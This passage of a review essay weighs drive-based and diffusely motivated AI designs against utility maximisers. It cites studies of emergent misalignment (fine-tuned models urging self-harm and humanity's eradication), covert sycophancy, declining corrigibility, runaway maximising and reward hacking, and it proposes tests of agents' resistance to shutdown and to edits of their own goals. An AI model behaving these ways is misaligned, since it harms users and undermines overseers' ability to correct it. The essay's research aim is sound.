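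Wang and colleagues compared D2A with three other agents based on language models, running 15 trials of each. They measured how human the agents' days looked and how unsatisfied the agents' desires were over time. D2A produced more convincing days than the others. This suggests that giving a language model several desires can keep it from repeating itself or doing one thing all day, which is a mild form of behavioural stability. The comparison provides less evidence about control, because an agent can ignore an instruction and still have a day that looks human.

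Mikeda and Goertzel accept that D2A benefits from having its own motives instead of only outside instructions. They object that its desires are still text in a prompt rather than lasting deficits that the program stores and updates. It also has no separate modulators and does not learn from the results of its actions. Their objection matters for predicting the agent because, if a language model estimates the agent's loneliness from a description, rewording that description could change the agent's needs even if it had spoken to nobody. Their own design avoids this problem, but so far only in theory.

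*Who and Where Am I?* (2026) gives desires to simulated humanoids that plan and act out whole days. One of them, Fiona, phones a friend in the morning and then dances to wake herself up. In a test of the planner, the researchers removed the desires from the part of the program that guides exploration. The agents could still find a way to fulfil 91% of individual desires, but they fulfilled every desire in a day only 45% of the time. The success rates were higher when desires guided exploration, because the agents looked for places and objects they would need. These results leave open how the agents would respond if someone tried to change their desires.

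### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared a drive-based agent with a utility maximiser of equal ability. *Having multiple selves* came close by using the same needs in two structures, and Metoyer also came close by training agents with and without needs in the same way. But all of those agents learned by maximising a reward, so neither experiment compared urges with maximisation. The flexible latching and Hertfordshire experiments compared drive-based agents only with other versions of themselves.

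None of the experiments tested whether an agent resists correction. Metoyer's reset button came closest to self-modification, but it changed only the level of the agent's needs, not its targets, weights or program. The agents also had little power. Those based on language models were the most capable, and their experiments measured whether the agents' daily behavior was convincing and whether their plans succeeded.

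A direct test would give several agents the same knowledge and planning ability, and change only how they choose actions. One agent would maximise an open-ended quantity, such as the number of appointments it arranges for a clinic. Another would maximise a utility function that peaks at fixed targets, and a third would have the same targets but act on its strongest urge, with a latch. Comparing the last two is essential because, if they behaved alike, any advantage over the open-ended maximiser would come from having targets, not drives. A constraint network trained for the same job could be added later.

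The researchers would first adjust the agents until they ran the clinic equally well. They could then introduce a mistake into one weight, or teach every part of an agent the same false lesson, and measure how much its behaviour changed. They could also let the agents edit their own gauges and targets. Other tests could order each agent to stop halfway through a job, or correct one of its goals and check a month later whether the correction had lasted. Repeating these tests with agents that plan further ahead and can act in more ways would show whether agents still behave well as they become more capable.

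Such an experiment would need many more runs than most of those above. If one design resisted 5% of orders to stop and another resisted 1%, researchers would need about 280 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten trials of each, they would most likely see no resistance from either.

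## What people and large language models show about diffuse motivation

Loosemore has no experiments to support his design, but he does point to evidence from outside the laboratory. Of his two classes of system, he counted zero logical AIs working at or near the human level and "approximately seven billion" swarm relaxation intelligences, the human population when he wrote. He concludes that nobody should make confident claims about the inevitable behaviour of a class with no working members when a class with billions of members is available for study.

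Large language models are a second source of evidence, which Loosemore did not have in 2014. They do not follow his design, but they resemble it enough to test parts of his argument.

### From human stability to machine stability

The appeal to people works only if human minds run on relaxation among weak constraints, human motives are mostly stable and decent, and the relaxation makes them so. Loosemore bases the first claim on McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, who held that weak constraints describe human cognition best, but their evidence concerned mainly perception and memory. People also have hunger, thirst and tiredness, which work much like MicroPsi's needs. A person who stops eating when full may do so because of a feedback loop between stomach and brain, not because of thousands of small preferences. Since everyone has both needs and weak constraints, observing people cannot separate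 their effects.

Seven billion people are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they share an evolved brain and body, a long childhood and a dependence on others. An engineer who inspected seven billion bridges built from one drawing would learn a great deal about that drawing but much less about bridges in general. A swarm relaxation machine would have a new design.

Human stability depends partly on circumstances too. A person who flies into a rage can usually hurt only a few people before relatives, employers or the police step in. If one person in a million would cause a catastrophe given the power, there would be 7,000 such people among seven billion, and the rest of us would be safe mainly because almost none of them has that power. A machine that nobody could stop would lack this safeguard, and if its owners ran many copies, any flaw in it would be in every copy.

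Even with these safeguards, human motives sometimes fail in the ways that Loosemore considers unlikely in a constraint system. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) treats addiction as a human form of wireheading. Dopamine normally reinforces behaviour that helps a person survive, but drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain can trigger the dopamine system directly. A heavy drinker may love their children, value their job and know what the next drink will do, yet one pathway in the brain can outweigh all these reasons not to drink.

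Conversion can change many of a person's motives together. Many members of the Peoples Temple joined because of its work against racism and poverty. They followed their leader, Jim Jones, to an isolated settlement in Guyana, where he controlled what they heard. In 1978, more than 900 people died there in a mass murder and suicide that he ordered. The members' motives had changed without brain injury, because a single source had influenced most of what they believed and wanted, and averaging does not remove this kind of shared error.

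Absolute rulers are a third difficulty. Stalin's policies killed millions of people, and as far as anyone knows he had an ordinary human brain. Loosemore answers that designers would leave out the modules for selfishness and aggression. That may be a good idea, but then he can no longer count people as working examples of his design, because no living person lacks those modules. The altered design has no working examples, and neither does logical AI.

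People also change their own motives only slowly. Kiefer points out that they can shift their bodies' set points by changing their habits, and can lastingly weaken even innate fears, but that deliberate, rapid and direct control is rare and usually takes sustained practice such as meditation. This slowness gives friends time to notice that something is wrong, whereas a machine that could edit its own connections might change as much in an afternoon.

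Humans show that a general intelligence can work without visibly maximising one quantity, and most humans behave tolerably under ordinary conditions. This does not establish whether a differently built mind would also behave tolerably with far more power and fewer checks.

### How far language models fit the description

A large language model meets several of Loosemore's conditions. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, hardly any of which have a clear meaning on their own. When it writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and no part of the standard design scores the state of the world that would result. It also relies heavily on context. It treats the word "bank" differently in a message about fishing than in one about mortgages, and a sentence from several pages earlier can change its answer.

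The resemblance is weaker in how the parts interact. In most language models, activity passes through layers in a fixed order to produce a piece of text, then the process repeats with that text added to the input. A model can reconsider by writing out its reasoning, but it does not settle into a stable state as Hopfield's networks do.

Training is a larger difference. Developers first adjust the weights so that the model predicts text well. They usually then train it against a reward, which may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check of its answers. A single number thus determines how a great many weights change together, and it shapes most of what the finished model does, even if the model computes no utility as it writes. Loosemore expected the constraints in a swarm system to be extremely independent, and this kind of training makes such independence unlikely.

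Language models can therefore test a narrower claim than Loosemore's, namely that spreading motivation over many parts keeps a system stable when the parts have learned from the same signals.

### Grasping what people mean

Large language models support Loosemore's view on one point. If someone asks a chatbot how to make their grandmother happy, it will probably suggest a visit or a phone call rather than a dopamine drip. Nobody gave it a formal definition of happiness, but it learned from human writing how happiness relates to company, health, dignity and consent, much as Loosemore expected a constraint system to draw on everything it knew about a concept.

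Developers now rely on this ability. In its Model Spec, OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave, and says they should consider what a person intends as well as the literal wording of a request. Working out intent from context is closer to Loosemore's picture than following a formula to the letter. OpenAI states this guidance in ordinary language, as Goertzel proposed for most of OpenCog's top-level goals.

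A published standard is not evidence that models meet it, and a system can understand an instruction without acting on it, as Loosemore's critics argued about the nanny. Experiments on what models choose and how they behave give more direct evidence of whether they meet the standard.

### Consistent choices and weak incentives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function describes language models' choices even though nobody programmed one. They assembled 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. Then they fitted a formula to the answers:

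P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1 and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle of preferences, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

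Some of these utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a decline in corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes to one's values, but add that it does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

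These results count against the view that diffuse systems have no consistent ranking. They are less of a problem for Loosemore, who allowed that a swarm system might compute utilities as long as they played no pivotal role. Finding out whether the rankings play such a role requires studying how the systems behave.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences motivate seven newer models. They first confirmed that the models chose consistently, with rankings fitted to their choices predicting 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. A model that cared about its favourite outcomes should have written better when one was the prize.

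A higher-ranked prize made no detectable difference to the quality of the entries. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the prizes, and they preferred the one written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The writing models could have done better, since when Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time. Entries written for a harmful prize were worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no stated prize. The models were therefore sensitive to some consequences, but not in proportion to their measured utilities. This is the best evidence here for Loosemore's claim that a diffuse system's utilities can have little effect on its behavior.

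Results differ when a model can choose its work. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to begin the one they picked. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, even at the same length of output. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. This effect measured 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which would reduce a question's chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar one from 50% to about 14%. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids telling an awkward truth without openly flattering anyone.

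More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. For everyday questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. For professional tasks, it weakened to −0.25 once the researchers excluded models with a strong tendency to pick the first or second option, and chance could easily explain that result. Wang and colleagues also argue that training objectives do not explain many of the preferences. For instance, developers reward models for doing tedious work, so an aversion to it is surprising. However, the researchers had no access to the models before fine-tuning, so they cannot say at which stage the preferences arose.

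The two experiments are compatible if a model's preferences affect which job it takes but not how well it does a job it already has. Those preferences would still matter for control, because an agent that selects its own subtasks could leave the tedious safety checks until last, and its designers could not foresee this from any list of their goals for it.

Consistent rankings are also not enough for a utility maximiser, because its choices depend on how much better one outcome is than another, as in the umbrella example. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) examined such magnitudes in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by describing a traveller's preferences to six models and asking what the traveller would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If a model says the traveller would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, it should also say that the traveller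 would be indifferent between them if the first cost $100 more. The models' answers departed from this rule by large amounts, and repeating the questions did not remove the discrepancies, so no single utility function could reproduce the answers. But the models were judging somebody else's preferences, and a model could do that inconsistently and still have consistent values of its own.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

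The evidence for robustness to error is weaker. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the finding by Betley and colleagues that gave emergent misalignment its name. Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity.

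Loosemore expected the many sound constraints in a diffuse system to correct a few bad ones, but here training on one narrow task changed behavior on others. Researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in music.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. Many studies use fewer than fifty questions, and their results depend on which model judges the answers and where the researchers set the threshold for "misaligned". A model that has become less competent can also look malicious. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They applied it to eight open models and thirteen sets of harmful training data, and excluded test items on the same subject as the training. For twelve of the sets,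 they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. The comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so the content of the bad answers caused the change, not the extra training. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

Other work shows that these results depend heavily on the models, tasks and training data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that, in two families of open models, insecure code had this effect only on versions specialised for programming. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment carried over easily to new subjects but much less to new kinds of task. A model that had learned to be a bad tutor in one subject was likely to be a bad tutor in others, but less likely to write bad critiques. *An Emergent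 Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the apparent cure depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could again push models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

#### A bad character or a near neighbour

Researchers disagree about why the lesson spreads, and their explanations have different implications for diffuse motivation. One explanation is that a model learns many characters from human writing, including villains, and that bad training data strengthens a villain. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such characters in four open models and identified features, which are patterns of internal activity with a recognisable theme such as sarcasm or manipulation.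 Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them back close to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

If one feature can do this, a model's motivation is more concentrated than one would expect from its billions of weights. The model may have something like the single point of failure that Loosemore wanted to avoid. That could also help designers, who could monitor and adjust one feature instead of thousands of constraints.

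Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used each model's internal activity before training on harmful data to measure how close 822 test prompts were to that data. After training, the models gave worse answers to the closer prompts. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Before training, it was −0.07. Presenting the same content in a different format, such as medical advice rewritten as computer code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Prompting a model to play an evil character did not produce the same relationship with distance.

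This somewhat supports Loosemore, because it means that the effect of bad training weakens on tasks less like the training data instead of spreading equally to everything. It also makes it less likely that a single internal direction controls misalignment in every model. Li and colleagues found the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and when they removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the medical model became more misaligned. Removing the direction found in the medical model itself reduced its misalignment.

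Both accounts may be partly right, since a villainous feature could respond most strongly to prompts that resemble the training data. Either way, the results fit the earlier calculation about correlated errors better than Loosemore's comparison with a cosmic ray. The researchers used a consistent lesson that pushed many weights the same way, rather than damaging a few at random, and the number of weights gave little protection.

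### Two targets at once

Language models can also lose behavioural stability without further training. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, tasks that should be easy for drive-based agents. In one, the model had to keep a level close to a target. At each step it could add any whole number of units, including zero, and the level then changed by a random amount, falling by 1 on average. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but whenever the level was more than 10 away from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit of deviation. It could see the rules, its past actions and its scores. Each model played ten games of 100 steps.

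With one target, both models mostly succeeded, topping up the level when it was low and waiting when it was high. With two independent targets, both sometimes lost control of the levels after a period of sensible play. In one game, GPT-4o mini kept the first level within a few units of its target while adding 310 units to the second, then 315, 320 and 325. On one step near the end, the second level was 10,984 units above its target of 100, and the model gained 325 points but lost 109,840. At the average rate of decline, the level would have taken about eleven thousand steps to return to its target.

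Another task involved two quantities without targets, and each added unit of a quantity was worth less than the one before. The model could add ten units in total at each step and did best by keeping the quantities balanced. In one game, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon began putting all ten units into the first quantity and left the second at 154. By the last step, adding ten units to the first earned it about 0.9 points, while adding them to the second would have earned 6.3. A hint about balance improved performance but did not eliminate such failures.

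The models had no incentive to behave this way, since runaway behaviour lost points. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including a general habit of maximising and a tendency for models to imitate their own earlier actions. The sequence 310, 315, 320, 325 looks as much like continuing a number pattern as pursuing a goal. Loosemore valued context because it brings more knowledge to each decision, but if imitation is the cause, context also leads the model to repeat its own mistakes.

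Pihlakas and Kuriakose illustrate types of failure but do not report how often each occurred, and both models they tested date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models would fail. The D2A agent balanced eleven desires well enough for its days to look human, though nobody gave it numerical targets to overshoot. Even so, BioBlue supports drive-based designs in one respect, because a one-line program that tops up each level to its target and otherwise waits could never have run away like this. Designers who want a language model to respect several limits over a long period may do better to store the levels and calculate the urges in ordinary code, as Mikeda and Goertzel propose.

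### Whether motivation has to come from within

Kiefer doubts that either approach addresses the underlying problem. He argues that digital agents lack motivation of their own and that this makes them prone to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward in ways its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its sensors register no mess may switch off its camera instead of cleaning.

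Kiefer's argument starts from physics. In a living thing, small random fluctuations in the body help to produce thought and action, so wanting something is part of how the organism keeps itself going. A digital computer must suppress such fluctuations so that its program runs exactly as written. The agent in the program follows its encoded reward, and nothing else in it could give it a reason to refuse a trick that raises that reward. Kiefer therefore expects reward hacking to increase as agents become more intelligent, because they will find more tricks.

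He sees some merit in needs and in distributed motivation. He writes that a "paperclip stabilizer" may be less threatening than a paperclip maximiser, and an objective spread over many computations should be at least slightly harder to tamper with than a single number. But he regards both as changes to what the program contains, and he thinks the problem is that the agent is a program at all.

Addiction is a difficulty for this view, because people have motivation of their own and still hack their rewards. Kiefer answers that such behaviour is pathological in people, whereas a pure reward-maximiser has no grounds for behaving otherwise. That answer describes an agent that values only the reward signal. Herd and colleagues suggest an alternative, an agent that judges outcomes by its present goals. It would leave its camera on because switching the camera off would leave the room dirty, and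 designers can write such an agent in ordinary code. It might still satisfy a badly written goal in an unwelcome way, but so could a living agent with a bad goal.

The preferences that Wang and colleagues measured also complicate the premise, because if training did not reward an aversion to tedium, the models have at least some dispositions that their designers did not put there. Kiefer could reply that a program still fixes these dispositions and that they involve no real wanting. Testing his claim would require comparing how often similar agents hack their reward on digital hardware and on hardware that uses physical noise in its computations. His paper reports no such comparison.

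Even if designers met Kiefer's condition, they would still have much of their work to do. Kiefer accepts that, on his account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, because they too are alive and have their own motivation. He adds that agreement on particular goals depends on other things, such as a similar culture and history of learning.
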